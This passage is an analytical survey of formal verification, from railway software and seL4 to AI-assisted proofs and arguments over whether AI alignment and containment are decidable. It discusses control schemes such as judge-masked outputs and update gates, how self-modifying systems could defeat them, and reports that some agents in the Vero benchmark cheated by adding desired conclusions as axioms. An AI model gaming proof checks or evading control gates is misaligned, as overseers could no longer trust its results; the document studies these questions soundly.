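Refinement can also replace one kind of data with another. Developers who use the B method first describe a system with sets and logic, then refine this abstract model into a concrete one that a tool translates into ordinary code. The railway magazine Le Rail (2021) gives the example of a train that must brake if it enters a forbidden zone. In the abstract model, the train and the zone are sets of positions along the track:

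```
emergency_brake = TRUE   exactly when   train ∩ zone ≠ ∅
```

The concrete model uses whole numbers and comparisons. If the train extends from `rear` to `front` and the zone from `start` to `end`, the condition for braking could become:

```
rear ≤ end  and  start ≤ front
```

The developer has to prove that the two conditions agree. If the train and the zone share a position `p`, then `rear ≤ p ≤ end` and `start ≤ p ≤ front`, so both comparisons hold. If both comparisons hold, the larger of `rear` and `start` is a position in both sets. If the developer had written `start < front`, the proof would fail for a train whose front is exactly at the start of the zone, a case testers could easily miss.

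RATP, which runs the Métro, started using formal methods when computers replaced relays and analogue electronics in its safety systems (Bonvoisin, 2017, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*). Its best-known project is the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998. The line's safety-critical software was written in 115,000 lines of B, which led to 27,800 statements to prove and 86,000 lines of Ada code (Atelier B, 2001). Developers did the refinement for line 14 by hand, but in a later project, for New York's Canarsie line, a tool derived 75% of the concrete model from the abstract one.

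According to the usual account, nobody found a bug in the line 14 software after the proof was complete. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP manager who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time", and reports that it is still in service. CLEARSY sells the tool that the developers used, and RATP commissioned the software, so neither is neutral. Still, a serious fault in a driverless train would have been hard to hide for 25 years.

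### Synchronous languages with bounded memory and time

A train controller repeats the same cycle indefinitely. It reads its sensors, computes a response and sends commands. Lustre, a language that French researchers designed in the 1980s, builds this cycle into every program. An equation defines the value of each variable in each cycle, as in this counter:

```
count = 0 -> if reset then 0 else pre(count) + 1
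```

The value before the arrow applies in the first cycle, and `pre(count)` is the value of `count` from the previous cycle. The compiler can determine that this program stores only one number between cycles and that each cycle takes a fixed number of operations. Lustre programs have no open-ended loops or recursion within a cycle, and they can't request more memory while they run. The compiler can therefore compute how much memory each program needs, and engineers can calculate the longest time a cycle may take on a given processor. If that time is shorter than the time between sensor readings, the program never falls behind. The compiler also rejects equations such as `x = x + 1`, in which a value depends on itself within the same cycle.

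Turner's codata guarantees that a server eventually answers each request, and Lustre adds a deadline. Lustre also fixes the size of its numbers, which makes a program a finite automaton. An algorithm can therefore decide whether an alarm will ever sound, although the automaton may have too many states to search. If the numbers could grow without limit, a program could simulate one step of a counter machine in each cycle, and the question would be undecidable.

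### The seL4 microkernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel that leaves services such as file systems to ordinary programs. An Australian research group completed a proof of it in 2009. Klein (2009) describes the result as functional correctness, which means that the C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. The kernel therefore never crashes, and one can predict what it will do in every situation, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

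The group connected the abstract specification to the C code in two refinement steps. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) describes the version in between, a model of the kernel in the functional language Haskell that served as an executable specification. Each refinement proof shows that the more detailed version does only what the less detailed version allows. Any property shared by all the behaviours that the abstract specification allows, such as never writing to a certain region of memory, therefore also holds for the C code.

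*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how they designed the kernel to make verification tractable. Its programmers use only part of C. For example, they never create a pointer to a local variable, because other code could then change the variable through the pointer, and every proof about the variable would have to account for such changes. They also avoid `goto` because it makes proofs harder to divide into parts. The kernel responds to interrupts only at chosen points, so most of its code runs without interruption.

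The proof still took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, it covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line it covers. The group spent about 25 person-years on the project, including designing the kernel and developing new tools. Heiser (2009) reports about 460 bugs, 160 of them in the C code. The rest were in the design and the specifications, so attempting a proof can also expose errors in what people are trying to prove.

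*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) states that the 2009 theorem assumes the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the boot code are correct. The group later proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. They also proved that the kernel enforces access rights and controls the flow of information between programs. These proofs don't cover timing, so they don't rule out attacks such as Spectre, in which a program infers secrets from how long operations take.

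### Whether verified software has fewer bugs

The best comparison between verified and ordinary software comes from compilers. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, together with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves as the source program prescribes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ordinary compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If a valid program prints different values when compiled by two different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong.

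In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. But in a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), they call it striking that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs they found in all the other compilers. CompCert's proof covers its middle end, the part that optimises programs.

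CompCert's known bugs came from outside the proof. Some were in the code that translated C source into the form the proof starts from, which had not yet been proved correct. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist.

All the compilers faced the same tests, but CompCert optimises less than its competitors and so has fewer opportunities for errors. Random tests also become less informative as developers fix the bugs that the tests find. By 2019 one of Csmith's creators could run a million tests on the unverified compiler LLVM overnight without finding an error. The result is still good evidence that proof prevents bugs, because the tests found bugs elsewhere but none in the part that the proof covers.

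Other verified systems have failed in similar places. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They traced the bugs to false assumptions, mostly about the interfaces between proved and unproved code.

### How far AI lowers the cost of proof

Twenty-five person-years of work for 7,500 lines of C is far too much for most software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that verified software is rare more because writing proofs by hand takes so much work than because of any limit of the theory. Language models could reduce this work, and they don't have to be trustworthy, because a proof checker rejects incorrect proofs.

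Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof. ("Vericoding" is their word for this task.) Each model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. They used more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
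|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny passes most of the proof to an SMT solver, and its integers have no size limit. Verus also uses a solver, but the model has to prove that numbers don't exceed the size Rust allows. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training was mostly on mathematics. Their tasks differed somewhat between languages, but *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications in all three and also found that models do best in Dafny.

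Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Success rates are much lower on harder problems. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,006 programming competition problems, using Rust and Verus. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems when no proof was required. It completed the proof for 13.8% when given the code and the specification. It produced a correct specification, code and proof together for only 6.8%.

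*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects, each with several modules. The agents could run the proof checker as often as they liked for 90 minutes, and a project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification. GPT-5.5 solved 27 projects and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but those it missed tended to depend on invariants shared across a project. The graders rejected some of its other proofs as cheating, and had to guard against tricks such as adding the desired conclusion as an axiom.

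The agents in *Vero* sometimes made proof easier as Dijkstra recommended, by choosing a different program. In five cases they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler but slower one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications for these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code.

The largest result so far involved much more human guidance. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT. They designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their prompts total about three times the length of the paper.

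| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 25 person-years | 102 days by two researchers with AI agents |
| Designed for verification | Yes | No |
| Assumed correct, besides the proof checker | Compiler, assembly code, boot code, hardware | Model of the processor, memory and devices |

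If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked full time, they spent about seven person-months, roughly a fortieth of the time seL4 took. AI probably accounts for much of this difference but not all of it. They could use an existing formal model of the RISC-V processor and an existing logic for concurrent programs, while the seL4 group had to develop many of its own tools. The theorems also differ. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types `echo hello world`, xv6 can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran xv6 to check that it responds. They didn't prove that xv6 keeps one program's secrets from another.

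On the other hand, xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, which the 2009 seL4 proof didn't cover, and the xv6 proof is about the compiled machine code. The proof has 240 lines for each line of source code. A proof checker verifies them, so people need to read the theorem and the hardware model but not the proof. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model, which other proofs may also have relied on.

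### Specifications that are too weak

A proof checker can't determine whether a specification captures what people want. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose its specification requires only this:

```
result >= 0
```

A function that always returns 0 can satisfy an incomplete specification for finding the largest number in a list, even when the list is 5, 3, 7. For a list that isn't empty, a complete specification would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

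Experts make similar mistakes in less obvious cases. Xie and colleagues reviewed their specifications by hand, then automatically tested 85% of them on deliberately wrong outputs. Of those tested, 60 (about 7%) accepted a wrong output. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list and returns −1 twice if the value is absent. The specification didn't exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of their successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.

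High acceptance rates can therefore be misleading. Vempaty and colleagues recreated an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for a set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of those had no condition on their results. Dafny had checked other properties, such as termination. Vempaty and colleagues point out that the example in the prompt had no such condition either, so the model may have copied it. The figure shows a problem with how people report verification more than it shows that models avoid difficult specifications.

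They also built a system that accepts a program only if its proof refers to a separate specification. Even then, 11.5% of the fully verified programs in one set of tasks and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Some failures may come from errors in translation or in the tests, but weak specifications are a likely cause, since a model wrote them too.

Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program can satisfy a specification, which exposed several errors in their benchmark. This method finds impossible specifications but not weak ones, since programs can satisfy those. Checking whether a specification accepts wrong outputs does find weak ones, but someone has to know which outputs are wrong. That is easy when a program must return the largest number in a list, but much harder when it must not cause harm in the world.

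## The argument that AI alignment is undecidable, and the reply that design can avoid it

AI researchers call a system aligned if it acts as people intend. Several papers argue that nobody could verify this even with a perfect specification of what people intend. They treat alignment or safety as a semantic property of a program, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program in a Turing-complete language. Researchers disagree about whether this matters for the AI systems people choose to build.

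### The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues

The best-known version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. It runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world through its output. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm humans and lets it run otherwise. Their argument has five steps:

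1. A control strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly determines, without causing any harm itself, whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. For any Turing machine T and input I, one can write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an action that harms humans. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I.
3. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.
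4. A superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine, its input may describe any machine to simulate, and at least one of its possible actions harms humans.
5. So no algorithm can contain a superintelligence in every case.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat the usual proof of Rice's theorem and are correct. Step 4 is an assumption, which Alfonseca and colleagues justify by saying that both the program and the world are arbitrarily complex. They need this assumption because step 3 is about all programs, while the conclusion is about one machine. Halting can be undecidable even for a single program if its input can contain other programs. For example, no algorithm can determine for every input whether a Python interpreter halts.

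Alfonseca and colleagues also consider restricting the program, but they reject the idea. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they expect a superintelligence to be software written in a Turing-complete language, with powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This argument is the weakest part of the paper, because they don't explain why such problems would require a machine to run arbitrary programs. Some programs written in Turing-complete languages can also be verified, as the seL4 group showed with a kernel written in C.

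### Why the ability to simulate any machine is not enough

Even if we grant step 4, step 5 doesn't follow. Consider this program, in which `simulate(D)` runs the program D in isolation and returns its result:

```
def R(D):
    result = simulate(D)
    if result == "FORBIDDEN":
        return "OK"
    return result
```

R can simulate any program, so no algorithm can determine on which inputs it halts. Yet R never returns the forbidden word, and two lines of its text are enough to prove this. The halting problem makes harm undecidable only if the machine can do something harmful after an arbitrary computation. In step 2, the harmful action is an explicit instruction, so a monitor could let the program run and stop it just before that instruction, without predicting anything. This doesn't work for harm that the monitor can't recognise, but the difficulty of recognising harm has little to do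 with the halting problem.

The definition of containment is also demanding because it requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A strategy that blocks every program it cannot verify as harmless avoids the contradiction. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, even in the best case, judgments about whether a machine is harmful will have some positive error rate, but their theorem allows all of these errors to be false alarms.

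### CSER's reply

CSER objected that people need to predict particular programs, not arbitrary ones. This is supported by an example from Alfonseca and colleagues, who mention about 40 five-state Turing machines that seemed never to halt, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof of whether each five-state machine halts, even though no general method exists for such questions.

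But an interpreter is also a particular program, so this objection fails for a system that runs whatever programs its input contains. CSER's more important reply is that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary, and a capable system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper could also execute any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

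Even if a system usually chooses sensible programs, a worst-case guarantee requires a design that prevents it from running the others, or at least limits what they can do. Developers have mostly gone in the opposite direction since 2021. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that AI systems increasingly write code, call tools and propose changes to their own components. A time limit removes part of the difficulty, because any program run for a fixed number of steps will stop. CSER also accepts that AI systems may remain unpredictable in practice simply because they are complex.

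Later papers repeat the impossibility claim with varying caution. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general systems, again assuming that such systems are universal. It suggests letting AI systems with different goals keep each other in check. Its experiment, ten debates between language models, measured how easily the models changed their stated opinions, so it doesn't test the mathematical claim. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) also argues that general guarantees are unattainable, but concedes that the known results concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

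### Building aligned systems from proven parts

Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, but propose a way to design systems for which it is decidable. Their method builds systems by combining proven parts. An algorithm can list every system that can be built this way, and each of them has the desired property.

The main example is halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so a network with a finite number of layers always halts.

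Loops can undo this guarantee. A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a special token that marks the end, and nothing ensures that it ever will. Developers therefore cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An AI agent adds an outer loop that calls the model repeatedly and feeds it the results of its actions. Even though each call halts, the agent may run forever. Some reasoning methods add another loop that replaces the model's signal that it has finished thinking with the word "Wait" to make it continue.

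Melo and colleagues want every such system to reach a final state that no input can make it leave. A counter that covers all the loops together can enforce this, whatever the system's objective is. They also suggest a utility function with a penalty for elapsed time that eventually outweighs any reward, but this works only if the system maximises that function. Trained systems may pursue a different objective from the one their designers specified, which is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to avoid.

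### Whether halting makes other properties decidable

According to Melo and colleagues, guaranteeing that a system halts makes its other properties decidable, including alignment. This is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. A LOOP program that simulates a machine for t steps always halts, but no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever returns 1.

The claim holds for inputs of a fixed size, because a checker can try them all. It also holds if a counter always stops the system within N steps, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input. This requires a single limit for all inputs, which the LOOP program lacks because it takes longer as t grows.

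The number of inputs is still a serious obstacle. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping such searches to around 2^80 cases, which would take two weeks on a computer that tested 10^18 inputs per second. That many cases would cover only inputs 80 bits long, or ten letters of ordinary text. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that testing every input is intractable and recommend a different method.

### Masking outputs with a judge function

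They assume a judge function J that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. For every input, there must also be a default output that J approves. One can then wrap any model M like this:

```
def masked(i):
    o = M(i)
    if J(i, o):
        return o
    return default(i)
```

This program returns only outputs that the judge has approved, so nobody has to analyse M. If the requirement is a prohibition, M doesn't have to halt, because if it runs forever, the program returns nothing that could violate the prohibition. Melo and colleagues need halting only because they also want an answer to every input.

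Agents make the judge's task harder, because a series of acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose J approves any bank transfer below $1,000. An agent in a loop could make a hundred transfers of $999, and J would approve each one. To prevent this, J would have to consider the whole history of the agent's actions.

The method also requires J to be computable, and some judges are not, even when people agree on what they want. Suppose an AI system writes programs, and J should approve a program exactly when it never deletes the user's files. By Rice's theorem, no computable J can do this. The system itself may be simple and always halt, but whether the programs it writes delete files is still undecidable. A computable judge that never approves a file-deleting program would have to reject some harmless ones too, for example those submitted without a proof of safety, as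 in proof-carrying code.

When an output is advice to a government or instructions to a robot, its effects depend on the rest of the world, and nobody knows how to write the judge J. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty and leave it to other research. Their construction is correct, but it guarantees only that outputs satisfy a test that someone has already written as a program.

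### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that Melo and colleagues' restrictions don't solve the problem. One objection rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem is about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, much like database tables. A first-order sentence makes a statement about such objects using "for all" and "there exists". Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can determine, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

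The proof describes the run of a Turing machine M as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of the tape. One can use M's rules to write a sentence stating that the first row is M's starting position, each later row follows from the one before, and M has halted in some row. A finite table that fits this description exists exactly when M halts. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts.

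Gumbau Mezquita interprets finite structures as hardware configurations. Exhaustive search can check a system on any single configuration, but no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a guarantee that covers every configuration, because it may modify itself and end up in any of them.

This is a different task from checking one system. An actual AI system runs on computers below some maximum size, and these have only finitely many configurations, so exhaustive search still works in principle. Even without a maximum, the theorem rules out only an algorithm for all sentences, not a proof about one system on all hardware. For example, the masked program above never returns an output without the judge's approval, however much memory the computer has. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is therefore a good reply to the claim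 that finiteness alone makes verification possible, but it doesn't affect systems built from proven parts.

### Properties that are decidable but hard to check

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking a single configuration can be intractable, because the problem is PSPACE-hard for properties in a sufficiently expressive logic. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with chess, which is finite but has about 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to examine.

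One of the theorem's stated consequences is too strong. According to the theorem, if PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, then some properties have no sub-exponential checking procedure. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, so there could still be one whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

More importantly, PSPACE-hardness concerns the worst case, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges. Großmann notes that a standard method of checking systems against statements about the order of events is also PSPACE-complete, yet chip designers use it routinely. The difficulty also depends on the property being proved. It is infeasible to prove that a chess program always plays the best move, but quite feasible to prove that it never makes an illegal one, because the program can be restricted to choosing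 from a list of moves that a verified procedure has produced.

### Verifiers that observe finitely many behaviours

According to another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems, for every bounded verification scheme there is an unsafe system that the scheme will keep approving forever. At each stage, such a scheme tests the system on a finite set of inputs and approves it if it behaves correctly on all of them. An unsafe system can pass by behaving correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others. If the inputs change from stage to stage, the system can modify itself to match, so that each version passes while remaining unsafe.

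This is a sound warning about testing, but the definition excludes checkers that read a program's text. A type checker can establish something about infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time must have a blind spot, because it can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. But a short proof can cover behaviour that nobody has observed, so the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a checker that accepts only programs whose last step clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 never accepts one that returns 2.

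Hoyrup's result is that a program's text adds only a size limit to what testing reveals. It applies only to checkers that are both sound and complete, so it supports Gumbau Mezquita less than it might seem to. The clipping checker can use the text because it is not complete. It rejects programs that stay between 0 and 1 for reasons other than clipping.

Gumbau Mezquita similarly argues that a supervisor verifying an AGI would have to be just as expressive as the AGI, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This may well apply to a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the AGI will do. But it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself. Appel and colleagues' small checker for the Sparc processor is one example.

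### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns each version into its successor. The theorem is that if the rule can destroy a property (and meets some technical conditions), no algorithm can determine for every version whether the next step will add or remove that property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when a version is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be.

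That conclusion doesn't follow, and the preprint's own example contradicts it. In that example, the property is "halts on every input", and the rule keeps the system's answer to input 0 but makes the next version run forever on all other inputs. If the current version has the property, the next version always lacks it. The theorem's question is undecidable here only because no algorithm can tell whether the current version has the property.

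The conclusion does hold for some other rules. For example, suppose the property is "returns 0 on input 0", and the next version, given input 0, runs the old version on input 1 and then returns 0. The next version keeps the property exactly when the old version halts on input 1, which is undecidable even if the old version is known to have the property.

All these rules can destroy the property, as the theorem requires, but a designer can choose a rule that can't. Suppose a system may rewrite the model M in the masked program any number of times but may not change the other lines. Every version then returns only approved outputs, even if the system never stops changing. This refutes the claim that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies when the rule is restricted, but regards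 the restriction as a loss of generality. This is true almost by definition, since the preprint defines general systems partly by their unrestricted self-modification. The theorems don't show how much capability such a restriction removes, which would be more useful to know.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a system that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility. Its initial software contains a utility function that measures success, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms about its hardware, code and environment.

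The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), this makes every rewrite globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a change that blocks a better one. Rewrites are optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function, either of which may be wrong. *2006* (2007) points out that the machine may remove its own proof searcher if it proves that doing so is useful. A system designed for safety would need a part that no rewrite can remove.

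Moser and colleagues study automated gates, which are programs that accept or reject each proposed update. They prove that no gate can accept exactly the updates that are improvements. Their proof resembles Strachey's. An update can run the gate on its own text, then behave badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, because an ordinary program could try all the possible choices and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate secret makes a harmful update harder to construct, but such an update still exists.

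A gate that accepts only updates proven to be improvements, like the Gödel machine's, avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness. Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. Under their measure of success, an update may be an improvement because the old version never finishes its task, and it is sometimes impossible to prove that the old version never finishes.

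### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Another difficulty arises when a system uses proofs to approve a successor that will also rely on proofs. Löb's theorem states that if a proof system T that includes basic arithmetic proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. For example, if T proved "if T proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it would also prove 1 = 2. So if T is consistent, it can't prove that everything it proves is true.

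Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves the action safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. Because the agent doesn't know what the successor will do, it would have to prove, for every possible action, that if T proves the action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that T already proves safe, so it can't approve the successor in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the agent can prove its successor's system consistent only if that system is weaker than its own, so a chain of agents would have to use weaker and weaker systems.

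Researchers have found ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, yet the strength of their proof systems never falls below a chosen level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noted that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties when they modify themselves.

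Engineers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker outside the part of the system that may change. People then decide whether to trust T, and T doesn't have to prove anything about itself. Each new version needs a direct proof of one specific property, such as never sending an output without the judge's approval. The obstacle returns only if the system tries to replace the checker, and people could reserve that decision for themselves.

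### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent modifies its own code to produce new agents, and the system evaluates them on coding benchmarks. The system keeps an archive of these agents and repeatedly selects some to modify further, so it can explore several lines of development at once. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a measure that takes an agent's whole line of descendants into account, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

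Tests don't need axioms about the world, and they can reveal improvements that nobody could prove. But they establish nothing about behaviour outside the benchmark. Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can improve a test score at every step while making the system worse. Suppose that a system has four tasks and the test has a time limit:

| Version | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved, but too slowly | Test score | All tasks solved |
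|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each update makes one task fast but stops the system from solving another. A gate based only on the test score accepts both updates, although the system ends up solving half as many tasks. This example involves no attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

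The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite their own code but not the process that selects agents from the archive. A similar design could add a proof checker that the agents cannot modify and require a proof of some safety property for every new agent, while the benchmarks continue to measure skill. But the agents' decisions come largely from a language model, so a useful proof would often have to cover the behaviour of a neural network.

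## Neural networks built so that their properties can be proved

A trained neural network is a long formula with fixed numbers in it, so in principle people can prove things about it. Most such proofs establish whether the output satisfies a given condition for every input in some region.

ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, is the classic example. It consists of 45 small networks, each of which takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. The system recommends the instruction with the lowest score. One property to prove is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

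For an image classifier, the region usually contains all images that differ slightly from a particular photo, and the condition is that the label stays correct. Ordinary networks often don't meet this condition, because an attacker can make them mislabel a photo by making changes too small for a person to notice.

### Why ReLU networks are decidable but hard

In the most common kind of network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with 0. This last step is the function relu(z) = max(0, z). If we know which neurons have negative results, the network becomes a linear formula, and an algorithm can search for a forbidden output in polynomial time by solving a list of linear inequalities. Trying every combination of negative and non-negative results therefore settles whether the network can produce a forbidden output, but a network with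 n neurons has up to 2^n combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it has up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

No known method avoids this growth in every case, because it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in the region produces a forbidden output. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs errors in the original proof and shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), explains that the difficulty comes from the neurons rather than the inputs, since the rest of the problem is easy once someone has guessed which neurons are active.

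A short construction shows why the problem is hard. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or not b", where each variable is true or false. It is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of values makes all the clauses true. We can build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

```
a_true  = relu(3*a - 2)      # positive only if a > 2/3
a_false = relu(1 - 3*a)      # positive only if a < 1/3
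miss    = relu(1 - a_true - b_false)   # for "a or not b"
output  = relu(1 - sum of all misses)
```

If some choice of values satisfies the formula, setting the inputs to 1 for true and 0 for false makes every miss 0 and the output 1. If no choice satisfies it, at least one clause has a miss of 1 for every input, so the output is always 0. Proving that the output never exceeds 0.5 therefore means proving that no choice of values satisfies the formula.

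*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that tests verification tools on networks of this kind. The organisers know in advance which of the 100 formulas have a solution, so they can catch tools that give wrong answers.

### Activations with exponentials

Some networks replace relu with a smooth function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so questions about them involve exponentials. Tarski's method decides statements about real numbers without exponentials, but nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide statements that include them. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm can verify networks with these smooth functions if and only if an algorithm can decide statements about real numbers with exponentials. According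 to *Verisig* (2018), an algorithm for verifying these networks exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. Under mild assumptions, an algorithm exists for networks with a single hidden layer whether or not the conjecture is true.

This gap in the theory matters little in practice, because a tool can enclose a sigmoid between straight lines and prove any condition that holds with some margin. Rounding matters more. Many tools reason about exact real numbers, but computers run the network with limited precision, so the arithmetic is part of the trusted base. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a violation may depend on how a particular program rounds.

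### Transformers and repeated generation

Language models are transformers. Their attention layers let each position in a text collect information from other positions, giving more weight to those that better match a query computed at that position. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied encoders, which read a whole input and accept or reject it. If inputs can be arbitrarily long, no algorithm can determine for every encoder whether it accepts at least one input. The reason, roughly, is that an encoder can check whether its input is a correct record of a machine's run, using attention to look up the matching part of the previous step at each position.

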